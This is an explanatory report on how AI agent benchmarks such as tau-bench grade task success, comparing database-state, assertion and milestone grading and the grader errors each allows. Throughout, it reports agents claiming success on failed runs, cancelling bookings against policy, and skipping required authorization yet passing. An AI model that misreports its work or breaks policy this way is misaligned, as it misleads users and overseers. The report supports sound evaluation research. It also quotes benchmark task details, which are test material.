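# Grading agent task success by database state, assertions or milestones, and whether the resulting accuracies can be pooled

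## How an agent's task is graded and how a grade can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions for looking something up or changing something in a computer system. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for judging whether each attempt succeeded. When a company announces that its new model solves a certain share of airline or retail tasks, the figure is the share of attempts that passed under that rule. Applying a different rule to the same attempts can give a different figure.

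### Tasks, runs and states

The best-known example is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that the company Sierra launched in June 2024. Its agent works for an airline or an online shop. Its successor, τ²-Bench, added a telecom company, and the current version, τ³-Bench, came out in March 2026 with corrections to some of the older tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline agent with access to records of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, along with six tools that read these records and six that change them. The agent also receives a written policy that states, for example, which tickets can be refunded.

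A task begins with a request from a customer, usually played by a second language model following instructions that the agent cannot see. Suppose the customer wants to move a flight. The agent looks up the reservation, checks the policy, asks the customer to confirm, calls the tool that changes the booking, and writes a closing message.

The state is the contents of the environment's records (databases, files, settings) at a given moment. The run is everything that happened in one attempt, in order: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and each change of state. Research papers often call the run a "trajectory". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, calls the run a "transcript" and the final state the "outcome". The grader is the program, model or person that gives a finished run a pass, a fail or a score. Many graders use a reference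 state, which is the final state annotated in the benchmark as correct for the task.

### Why the agent's word is not enough

Comparing an agent's steps with those of one correct run can fail a successful attempt, because a task rarely has only one correct run. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) point out in *ToolSandbox* that an agent may complete a task with different tools, with the same tools in a different order, or through trial and error. For example, an agent might try to send a text message, get an error because the phone has no service, switch the service on and send the message successfully. A step-by-step comparison with a run that switched the service on first would fail this agent even though it completed the task.

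The agent's own account is also not enough to grade a task. In Anthropic's example, an agent can end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but the task succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Agents often claim success on runs that fail. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs among 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight model families. The agent claimed that the action was complete in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer has tools to check the phone. Coding agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, file an explicit status when they finish, and 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status had reported success. That figure is not an estimate for agents in general, because the runs came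 from older models and Advani left out agent designs that report success whatever happens. Some of the claims may also have been true, since the analysis accepts the benchmark's verdict of failure, which can be wrong. Even so, a benchmark that relied on agents' own reports would pass many of the runs it now fails.

A third shortcut is to have another language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Companies that run agents in live services often do this because nobody has annotated a correct final state for a real customer's request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which a customer asks the airline to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow it, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway and the conversation ends politely. The model judge passed this run, but the benchmark's own check failed it because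 the database no longer matched the reference state. Human annotators confirmed eleven forbidden changes of this kind in a sample of 120 runs. The judge in Im's main experiment passed all eleven, and a judge built on a much stronger model still passed six.

### Three ways to grade

Benchmark authors have therefore mostly written checks that a program can carry out, and three schemes recur.

Database-state grading passes a run if the whole final database equals the reference state. Tau-bench uses this method and, on some tasks, also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. New benchmarks still use the method. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduced UI-TAU Bench, which counts a session as a success only if it produces exactly the reference state.

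Assertion-based grading replaces the complete reference state with a list of conditions on the result, and a run passes if all of them hold. Tau2-bench supports several grading schemes, but its telecom domain uses only this one. In one type of telecom task, the customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on, and the grader checks afterwards that the service status is "connected".

Milestone-based grading looks at what happened during the run. Each ToolSandbox task specifies events that must occur and the order in which they may occur, and the grader scores how closely the run matches them. For the text message on a phone without service, Lu and colleagues require that the cellular setting be turned on and that the agent search the contacts with the correct arguments, in either order. The agent must then call the sending tool, and the right message must end up in the messaging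 database. A task can also list forbidden events, which ToolSandbox calls minefields. If any of them occurs, the whole score is zero.

These grading methods can overlap. For example, AppWorld's graders are unit tests on changes to the database. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026), they check whether the agent made the requested change, which tables changed, and whether the agent edited or deleted existing records.

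The schemes differ in what benchmark designers must specify in advance and in which errors the grader can miss. Suppose an agent does what the customer asked but also alters an unrelated record. Database-state grading fails the run because the final database differs from the reference. A list of assertions passes it unless one of them covers that record, and milestones pass it unless the designers forbade the change. If two different flights would serve the customer equally well, a single reference state contains only one of them, so an agent that books the other fails, whereas an assertion such as "the new flight leaves before noon" accepts both. If the agent must check a customer's identity before changing the booking, the final database may be the same whether or not the check took place. Only milestones, which apply to the run itself, are designed to distinguish these cases, but they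 require the designers to anticipate every acceptable route.

All three methods also depend on the tools having done what they reported. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records. When an agent tries to write to a record, it receives a message that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but nothing the agent reads discloses it, and the grader uses the message as evidence that the write took place. The resulting success rate measures whether agents sent the right request, not whether a record changed.

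### What counts as a wrong grade

Let *y* be the grader's verdict on a run and *h* the true outcome, where each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) uses these letters in an audit of four families of tool-use benchmarks, with *h* judged by experts who read the complete run. A grader is valid on a run when *y* = *h*, and every published score rests on the assumption that this is true of nearly every run. A grader can be wrong by passing a failed run (*y* = 1, *h* = 0) or by failing a successful one (*y* = 0, *h* = 1).

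A false pass is a run that the grader passes (*y* = 1) even though the agent did not properly do the task (*h* = 0). In one tau2-bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed. The database had not changed, and the grading criteria did not explicitly require a return.

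A false failure is the reverse, with *y* = 0 and *h* = 1. In another task from the same audit, the customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The grader searched the reply for "1628" because the answer key mistakenly included flights the customer had asked to cancel. It failed the run, although the final database was right and the agent had made all five expected tool calls correctly.

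A path-dependent failure is a fault in how the agent reached the result, one that the final state alone does not show. For example, an agent may bypass a required authorization and then make exactly the right change to the booking. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) note that outcome-based benchmarks score such a run the same as one that followed every step, and they estimate that 27% to 78% of reported tau-bench successes conceal some violation. The range is wide and a language model did most of the judging, so the figure suggests that the problem is large but is not a reliable measurement of its size.

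Whether a path-dependent failure is also a false pass depends on what *h* means. If *h* = 1 requires only that the right records exist at the end, the grader was right to pass the agent that skipped the authorization. If *h* = 1 also requires that the agent followed the policy throughout, that verdict is a false pass. Im deals with this by asking annotators three questions about each run instead of one, namely whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it changed data when, and only when, it should have. The policy question gave the most trouble. Two people reading the same policy document disagreed so often that they met to agree on a criterion, and they decided to judge compliance by the final state, regardless of missteps that the agent corrected during the conversation. This choice is defensible, but it excludes some path-dependent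 failures from *h* by definition, so a grader that checks only the final state will seem more accurate against these labels than against stricter ones.

A flight-booking task in tau2-bench raises the same difficulty with a run that the grader failed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. Anthropic treats the grade as a false failure, because the model was capable enough to find a solution that the fixed test did not allow for. An airline that had to honour the loophole might well consider the grade correct. Anthropic's guide says elsewhere that a good task is one on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. If they would not, *h* has no clear value, and no grader can be valid on that task until somebody decides what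 counts as success.

A score can also mislead when the grader works correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. Outcome validity holds when a positive grade is equivalent to success at the task, which is the condition *y* = *h*. Task validity holds when success at the task is equivalent to having the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, some of tau-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer wants to change a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns nothing leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct final state, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, since the empty agent passes without knowing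 any of the ticketing rules. One could equally call each of these runs a false pass, because the customer never got an answer. Either way, repairing the database comparison would not help, because it worked as intended.

An agent may also fail a run because the simulated customer made an error, even when the grader works perfectly. Barres and colleagues found critical errors by the simulated customer in 12% of the retail conversations they checked and 6% of the telecom ones.

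Anyone who builds a benchmark or judges a published score therefore needs to know which grader suits a given task and what an average means when it combines scores from different graders. The choice of grader depends on how many different final states would be acceptable, whether the order of steps matters, and whether passing a failed run or failing a successful one would do more harm. The question about averages arises even within a single benchmark. Tau2-bench keeps tau-bench's database comparison for its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks but grades its 114 telecom tasks by assertions alone, so one success rate over all 279 combines verdicts based on different evidence. Im argues that evaluators with access to different information do not belong on a single leaderboard. That argument concerns several evaluators scoring the same runs, and whether it also applies to an average across different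 tasks depends on how often each grader errs and in which direction.

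## Grading by comparing the final database

Tau-bench brought database-state grading to customer service tasks in 2024, and the current version still uses it for airline, retail and banking tasks. The method takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same run. Its main weakness is that the reference state must be correct and the only correct outcome.

### How tau-bench computes its reward

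The designers of a task list the tool calls, with exact arguments, that a correct agent would make to change the database. To grade a run, a program executes these calls on a fresh copy of the database to produce the reference state, then checks whether the agent's final database is identical to it. Calls that only read from the database don't affect this check, so an agent can look up the wrong order first, or look up the right one five times, and still pass. It can also make two independent changes in either sequence, since the final database is the same.

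Customers sometimes want information as well, and an answer leaves no trace in the database. For these tasks the designers also list strings, such as amounts of money, that the agent's messages must contain. The reward for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference state and 0 if it is not, and r_output is 1 if every listed string appears in the agent's messages and 0 if any is missing. Because the two factors multiply, a run that gets the database right but leaves out one figure scores zero, the same as a run that gets everything wrong.

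The 2024 paper that introduced tau-bench describes a retail task in which a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only a return or an exchange on the same order, not both. If she can't do both, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and she also wants to know what each would save. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the only change in the reference state is the return of the bottle. An agent earns r_action = 1 if it makes that return and changes nothing else. It earns r_output = 1 if "54.04" and "41.64" both occur as substrings of its messages.

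An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only the refund rightly gets 1 × 0 = 0, as does one that quotes both amounts and then makes the exchange, with 0 × 1 = 0. But an agent would pass if it mixed up the amounts, told Davis that the exchange would save $54.04, and still returned the bottle, because a substring search does not check which amount the agent attached to which option.

Because this grading method penalizes wrong writes but not extra reads, it also affects what researchers find when they study failures. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted how far the number of writes and the number of reads in each run departed from the reference, for three models on both domains. Each extra or missing write was associated with a drop of 55% to 96% in the odds of passing, depending on the model and domain, compared with 1% to 19% for each extra or missing read. The paper concludes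 that agents fail mainly at the steps that change something. That may be true, but the result partly follows from the grading rule, since a wrong number of writes almost always produces a different database and a superfluous read never does.

### The assumption of a single correct database

Requiring an identical database is fair only if each task has only one correct final database. Ordinary requests rarely meet this condition. For example, "Exchange it for a cheaper one" could have several acceptable outcomes.

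Tau-bench's designers dealt with the problem by revising the customer's instructions. They drafted a task, let an agent attempt it, read the run, and rewrote any instructions that left a choice open. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Davis's preference for the larger saving is the kind of detail the instructions need, because without it both the return and the exchange would be correct.

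However, trial runs reveal an alternative only if the agent happens to try it. The agents of 2024 also failed so often that a task with a wrong reference could easily look like a hard one. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon later reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and found many in which the assumption did not hold.

Comparing final databases fails most obviously on free-text fields. "Suite 12" and "Ste. 12" are the same address, but they produce different databases. Limiting a tool to a fixed set of options helps, but not always. In tau-bench, a customer who cancels an order must say either that it is no longer needed or that it was a mistake. In two retail tasks either reason would do, but the reference state contained only one.

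Comparing final databases can also reject an acceptable outcome when the customer would be equally happy with several. One airline task accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free checked bags. In another, the customer asked for the second-cheapest flight, and two pairs of flights fitted that description. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In a typical case, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

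Some references were wrong. In another task on Davis's order, the reference exchanged an item for itself, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the reference issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer had done neither. An error like this produces both false failures and false passes, because an agent that follows the policy fails and one that issues the certificate passes.

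Some of the faults on the list could not have affected a score. Several corrections remove an unnecessary calculator call from the reference, or allow the agent to cancel one order either before or after changing another. Neither kind of correction changes a grade based only on the final database. The number of corrected tasks therefore overstates the number of wrong grades.

Tau-bench acknowledges that a reward of r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which is a path-dependent failure. The audit shows that r = 1 is not necessary either when two outcomes are equally good or the reference is wrong.

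### What the corrections did to scores

By the estimate of Cuadron and colleagues, faults in the tasks limited the score an agent could reach to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, which repairs the references, lists several acceptable outcomes where there are several, and adds detail to the instructions. They then ran three models of 2025 on both versions, averaging over three runs:

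| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The airline scores rose by between 9 points, for Qwen3, and 34 points, for GPT-5, which went from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the original gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the corrected tasks is much less likely to be. The faulty tasks seem to have hidden a real difference between the models, which matters more to someone choosing a model than all the scores being too low.

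The increase reflects easier tasks as well as corrected grading errors, because fuller instructions make a task easier. For example, an agent that had to guess between two credit cards is now told which one to use. Some of the corrections are also debatable. In one airline task, the customer claims that someone on the phone has already approved a cancellation. The original reference left the booking unchanged, and the corrected one cancels it. The right outcome depends on whether the airline wants its agents to take a customer's word that a cancellation was approved.

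Other maintainers removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline domain, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The best score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that Princeton kept. If the two leaderboards cover the same agents, the leader on the 26 sound tasks passed at most about a third of the faulty ones. Dropping tasks avoids disputes about the right answer, but 26 tasks give a noisier score than 50, and the remaining tasks may be simpler.

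Tau2-bench fixed some code but kept the faulty airline and retail tasks. The main benchmark did not include the corrections until tau3-bench, for which Barres and colleagues adopted many of Amazon's revisions and several from Anthropic. Sierra's *tau2-bench* repository reports more than 75 fixes in total. They remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, fix impossible constraints, and specify what should happen when the customer's first choice is unavailable.

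A tau-bench score therefore means little without the version. When the benchmark came out in 2024, Sierra reported that agents built on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. At the launch of tau3-bench, text agents with reasoning reached about 85%. Models improved greatly in between, but the tasks also changed, so the two figures do not show how much of the gain came from each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page now marks that version as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to separate good models. Wrong references matter most when scores are this high. If an agent fails 8% of tasks and a quarter of those failures are grading errors, correcting them lowers its error rate to 6%, which can change its rank.

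### Repeating a task with pass^k

An airline cares whether an agent can handle the same request every time, which a single run per task cannot show. Tau-bench introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It falls as *k* grows, whereas the better-known pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, rises.

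To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the *c* runs that pass. The estimate for the task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. It is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed. Suppose an agent passes 6 of 8 runs and *k* is 2. There are C(8,2) = 28 pairs of runs, and C(6,2) = 15 of them consist of two passes, so the estimate is 15/28, or about 54%. Squaring the pass rate of 6/8 would give 56%. That shortcut comes out too high on average because it also counts each run as paired with itself. For the same eight runs, pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%, since only one pair contains two failures.

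The averaging over tasks comes last, which affects how to read the result. On the old airline leaderboard, in the repository where Barres and colleagues now direct users to tau2-bench, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a pass^1 of 46% and a pass^4 of 22.5%. If the model had had a 46% chance of success on every attempt at every task, pass^4 would have been only 4.5%, so it must have passed some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

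Pass^k measures consistency and does not correct for grader errors. If the reference for a task is wrong, an agent that does the task properly fails every run. A perfect agent on a benchmark with wrong references for 30% of its tasks would score 70% on both pass^1 and pass^8. Wrong passes also repeat. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state every time, so its pass^8 equals its pass^1.

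Ambiguous tasks also distort pass^k by making an agent look unreliable. Suppose an agent helping the customer with two credit cards picks each card half of the time. Every run serves the customer equally well, but only half match the reference, so the agent's pass^1 on this task is 50% and its pass^4 is about 6%. The fault is in the reference state, which accepts only one of two good answers. A steep fall from pass^1 to pass^4 is therefore a reason to read the runs before drawing conclusions about the model.

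### Letting a language model infer the final state

Database-state grading needs a working database, tools that change it correctly, and code that resets it between runs. These take a lot of work to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, proposed proxy state-based evaluation to get the benefits of database-state grading without building the database. They presented it in the industry track of the ACL conference in July 2026.

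Each task in their benchmark has a written scenario containing the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the initial contents of an imaginary database, the expected final state, and the agent's expected behaviour. When the agent calls a tool, a language model makes up the tool's reply from this information. Another model, the state tracker, uses everything that has happened so far to infer what the database would now contain. It records a change only if the tool's reply indicates that the write succeeded. When the conversation ends, a model judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer caused the failure. A separate judge checks for replies in which the simulated tool or customer invented facts.

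A team can set up such a benchmark quickly and test an agent before engineers finish building its tools. Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios covering shopping, payments, disputes and account security. A model judge can also accept two wordings of the same note, which an exact comparison cannot. But somebody still has to write the expected final state and may get it wrong, and the method adds new errors.

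The tracker is one source of error. Three people checked 50 of its updates and found 92% of them correct, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The simulated tools read from the state the tracker infers, so a wrong balance in its record can appear in the next reply to the agent as well as affect the grade. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the tracker with a weaker model, the share of runs with invented tool facts rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. They have the tracker reread the whole history at each step, so an early mistake need not carry forward.

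The judge is another source of error. Chuang and colleagues report that it agrees with human experts more than 90% of the time. But on the most important verdict, whether the agent had completed the goal, two experts and the judge all agreed in only 82.7% of a sample of conversations. The figures need not conflict, since agreement among three is harder to reach than agreement between two, but the lower one leaves room for many wrong grades.

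The score depends on which models run the benchmark. In the standard set-up, one OpenAI model simulates the customer and the tools and also serves as the tracker and the judge, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completes 85.8% of the test tasks. The same agent completes 75.8% when GPT-5 runs the simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge, and 86.6% when Gemini fills every role. The other four agents also score 5 to 12 points lower in the mixed set-up, but all five rank in the same order in every set-up.

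Proxy states are therefore more useful for ranking agents than for measuring what share of tasks an agent can do. A team can use them to check whether its new agent is better than its old one, provided it keeps the same models in every other role. A coded database is still better when the success rate itself matters, or when an agent might damage unmentioned records. A tracker can miss such damage, and the scenario may not list the record at all.

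## Grading by assertions about the result

Assertion-based grading checks only the stated conditions, so it can accept several final databases. Suppose a customer asks to move to any Friday morning flight in the same cabin. The designers might require that the new flight is on Friday and leaves before noon, and that the cabin has not changed. If four flights meet these conditions, four different final databases pass.

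A program checks each condition and gives it a value *c*, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. With *m* conditions, the verdict on the run is

y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

so one unmet condition is enough to fail the run. Comparing the whole database with a reference state is a special case with a single, very demanding condition. Every condition that the designers leave out enlarges the set of final states that pass, and every condition they add shrinks it.

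### How tau2-bench builds its telecom tasks

Tau2-bench's telecom tasks use two databases, one for the company's records of customers, lines and plans, and one for the state of the customer's phone. While looking for a fault, the agent may have the customer switch on Wi-Fi or disconnect a VPN. The customer is unlikely to mind these changes if calls work again, but a comparison with a single reference state would fail the run because of them.

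Barres and colleagues wrote a program that assembles these tasks from small faults, which they call subtasks. Each subtask has three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for example by switching airplane mode on.
- Solution functions repair it, using only tools that the agent or the customer has.
- Assertion functions test the final state, for example by checking that the service status is "connected".

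The program sorts the subtasks into 15 groups, putting mutually exclusive or alternative faults in the same group. To make a composite task, it takes at most one subtask from each group and joins their functions. This produces 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues sampled the 114 in the benchmark, each combining two to nine faults.

In one of the simplest tasks, a customer called John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The initialization functions have switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The only assertion is that the service status is "connected". In a sample run, the agent first asks Smith to turn airplane mode off, but the phone still has no signal. The agent then has him reseat the SIM card, and the status bar shows a full 5G signal. The assertion holds, so the run passes. It would also have passed if Smith had reseated the card first.

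The program tests each composite task before any agent sees it. It applies the initialization functions and then the solution functions, and confirms that every assertion holds at the end. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function is applied. In Smith's case, the assertion must still be false when airplane mode is off but the SIM card is loose. These checks rule out two faults of the older airline tasks by ensuring that every repairable task has at least one solution that passes and that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing.

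However, the checks cover only broken, partly repaired and fully repaired phones. They never include a case where the phone works but the agent has done other harm. The telecom policy requires the agent to identify the customer before giving technical support and to confirm the price before changing a plan. If an agent moved Smith to a more expensive plan without asking while he was reseating his SIM card, his service would still be "connected" and the agent would pass.

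### Five criteria within one benchmark

Tau2-bench's designers can choose from five criteria, and each task uses only some of them:

| Criterion | What must be true for the run to pass |
|---|---|
| Database check | The final database equals the reference state |
| Status assertions | Stated conditions on the final state hold |
| Natural-language assertions | A description of the run is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" |
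| Communication check | The agent's messages contain the required information |
| Action matching | Every solution function appears among the tool calls in the run |

Telecom tasks use only status assertions, but an anonymous guide to the code of the newer version, *Tau3 Bench*, describes an exception. When neither the agent nor the customer can repair a fault, the agent should transfer the customer to a human, and the grader also uses action matching to check that it did. Status assertions alone can't check this, because the phone stays broken whether the agent transfers the customer or gives up.

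The choice of criteria changes what counts as success. A retail agent fails if it processes the right return but also changes the customer's default address, whereas a telecom agent can pass even if it changes the customer's plan while repairing the phone.

### Three kinds of check for one hotel booking

ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in 2026, lets designers write such checks as ordinary test code. It comes with a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the design with the example of a customer who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking contains no special requests and the support ticket is open. By the end, the booking must contain the customer's preference, and the ticket must be closed with the correct resolution.

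Microsoft's examples contain three kinds of check for this task:

| Kind of check | Core of the code | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | `result_db_hash == golden_db_hash` | Only a database identical to the reference state |
| Field assertion | `ticket["status"] == "solved"` | Any database in which this ticket is solved |
| Question to a judge model | `judge.text_yesno(x.response, ...)` | Any reply that warns the customer that the room depends on availability |

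A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice two databases that differ at all have different hashes. The first check is therefore database-state grading written as an assertion.

The judge model checks the one requirement that can't be checked from the records. There are many ways for an agent to tell a customer that a quiet room is not guaranteed, so searching for a fixed phrase would reject good replies. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about a single fact, which should leave less room for error than asking a judge whether the whole run succeeded, as Im did.

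Microsoft advises against checking the order of tool calls, for the same reason that Lu and colleagues gave. Its example of a bad test would fail an agent that completed the task but read the ticket first or skipped an unnecessary check of the customer's profile. Microsoft still uses tool calls as evidence when a task requires or forbids a particular action.

The released benchmark is stricter than these examples suggest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grades all 507 tasks by comparing the final database with a single reference state, and that only 30 tasks add a question for the judge. Li and colleagues also excluded requests with several defensible outcomes, so agents can take different routes but must reach the same result. In this report's terms, the benchmark mainly uses database-state grading. Benchmarks that use "assertions" can differ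 this much, so developers have to read a benchmark's tests to learn how it treats alternative results.

On the other 477 tasks, an agent could make the right change, tell the customer it had refused the request, and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this weakness because using a judge model on every task would make the scores less consistent.

### Exact checks without a judge

*AutomationBench*, by Shepard and Salimans (2026) of the automation company Zapier, tests agents on tasks across 47 simulated business apps. Its grader checks exact strings and the structure of the final records, without using a judge model. An agent gets no credit for a partly finished task. When a task requires judgement, such as deciding how urgent a request is, the agent must record its decision in a field that a program can read, for example a status or a score.

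In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event clash at two o'clock. The agent has to consult a priority policy, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the one with lower priority, and post a summary on Slack. The calendar event takes priority because a chief technology officer is attending, and the policy ranks such meetings first. An outside partner has emailed to claim that the Zoom meeting should take priority, but the policy requires the agent to ignore such requests.

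Six of the task's eleven checks are negative assertions, which fail the run if something happened that should not have. For example, three other Zoom meetings must keep their titles, and nobody may post in the general Slack channel. Shepard and Salimans added negative assertions to stop agents from passing by doing far too much, such as emailing everyone in the company to make sure the right person gets the message.

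### Conditions that nobody wrote down

An assertion grader's typical fault is to pass a run that breaks a condition the designers never wrote. The calendar in the meeting task also contains an event called "Team Standup", which none of the listed checks protects, so an agent that deleted it would pass if it did everything else correctly. The listed checks also require the Slack summary to contain the name of the winning event and the ID numbers of both meetings, but a message that named the wrong winner could contain all three. Shepard and Salimans simplified their printed examples, so the real tests may be more complete, but unit tests for coding agents have the same weakness.

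Designers can add more negative assertions, but only for mistakes they foresee. A no-other-change check covers the rest by forbidding every change that no assertion accounts for.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) state this check formally in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project tracker Linear. Their grader records the whole database before and after the run and lists every difference between the two. Each assertion specifies whether a record should have been added, deleted or updated, which table it belongs to, what its fields should contain, and how many such records there should be. The no-other-change check is

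clean = 1 if ΔS \ cover(A, F) = ∅, and 0 otherwise

where ΔS is the set of changes, A is the set of assertions, F is the set of fields that the grader ignores, and cover(A, F) is the set of changes that A and F explain. The backslash removes the explained changes from ΔS, and the run is clean if nothing is left. A run passes only if it is clean and every assertion holds.

In one Box task, the user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the misfiled copy and add a tag to the other. One assertion accounts for the deletion and another for the tag. If the agent also deletes a file about Chile, no assertion accounts for that change, so the run gets zero. The designers did not have to predict that the agent might delete this file.

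If the assertions specify the value of every field that should change, this method works much like a comparison with a reference state. Several results can pass if the assertions leave some values open, but a run that makes unwanted changes elsewhere in the database still fails. This suits the case of the customer who would accept any Friday morning flight. Tau-bench compares the whole database, so Pysklo and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it does not check for unrelated changes.

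Unwanted changes are common enough to make the check worthwhile. Li and colleagues found an extra record or other unintended effect in 43% of 79,853 failed runs on ThinkingBox. Many of these runs also had other faults, so the figure does not show how many would have passed without the check.

The check is also difficult to set up, because the grader must ignore fields that the software changes by itself, such as the time of the last update. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed the assertions and the list of ignored fields for every task by hand. Deciding which changes to permit is harder in a system where one change sets off others. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment of this kind on the business platform ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that can cause further changes across connected databases. If the designers leave one of these automatic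 changes off the permitted list, the grader fails agents that did nothing wrong. If they permit all changes to a table, the grader can miss damage within it.

The check also fails runs that leave harmless extras, such as an empty folder the agent created while organizing files and left behind. Whether such a run should fail depends on the user. A company may reasonably want no unrequested changes in its accounts, while someone tidying a personal calendar may not care.

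Pysklo and colleagues report two scores for each model, and the two scores can rank models differently. The pass rate is the share of runs in which every assertion holds and nothing else has changed. The partial-credit score gives credit for each assertion that holds, so a task with ten assertions counts ten times as much as a task with one. Any change that the assertions don't account for reduces the credit for the whole task to zero. Grok 4.1 Fast has a slightly higher partial-credit score than Gemini 3 Flash, at 74.9 against 73.8, but it passes only 52% of runs, compared with Gemini's 67%. The pass rate is more useful to someone who needs finished work, since a half-completed task may take a person as long to repair as to do from scratch.

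### Assertions that are stricter than the request

An assertion can also require something the user never asked for. In another AutomationBench task, the agent reads an email about a fire drill, creates a task in the project tool Asana, and announces the task in a Slack channel. The grader requires the Slack message to contain the string "Due: 2026-02-18", but the prompt doesn't ask for the date in the message, let alone in that format. An agent that announced the task and wrote "due 18 February" would have done what the user asked and still failed.

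The printed version of the task is simplified, so the full version may specify the format elsewhere. Shepard and Salimans also report that agents often paraphrase text even when their instructions require exact values, and those agents should fail. A string match can fail either because the agent didn't follow the instructions or because the instructions never specified the format, so someone has to compare the assertion with the instructions.

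Shepard and Salimans wrote hints for each task that told the agent which functions to call and gave clues about the inputs, but not the values. With these hints, even small models scored roughly 80% to 100%. Without them, the best model at the benchmark's launch in April 2026 scored 9.9%. Agents can therefore satisfy most of the assertions. But if a hint contained a clue to a required format, success with the hint does not show that the original request was clear enough.

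Microsoft's general advice is that each assertion should test one condition, have a clear pass or fail result, and concern what happened. An assertion can follow this advice and still reject a correct answer. One of Microsoft's examples is that a response contains "15 days", but a program that searches for that exact string would reject "fifteen days".

The remedy depends on whether the wording matters. If another program will read the Slack message, the exact format is part of the job, and the designers should put it in the request. If only people will read it, the designers can check the date in the Asana record, where it has a fixed format, and leave the message's wording unchecked. If the message itself must mention the date, the grader can accept several formats or use a judge model to answer one narrow question. The judge model will accept more wordings than a list of formats, but it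 may also accept a wrong date.

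## Grading by milestones and forbidden events

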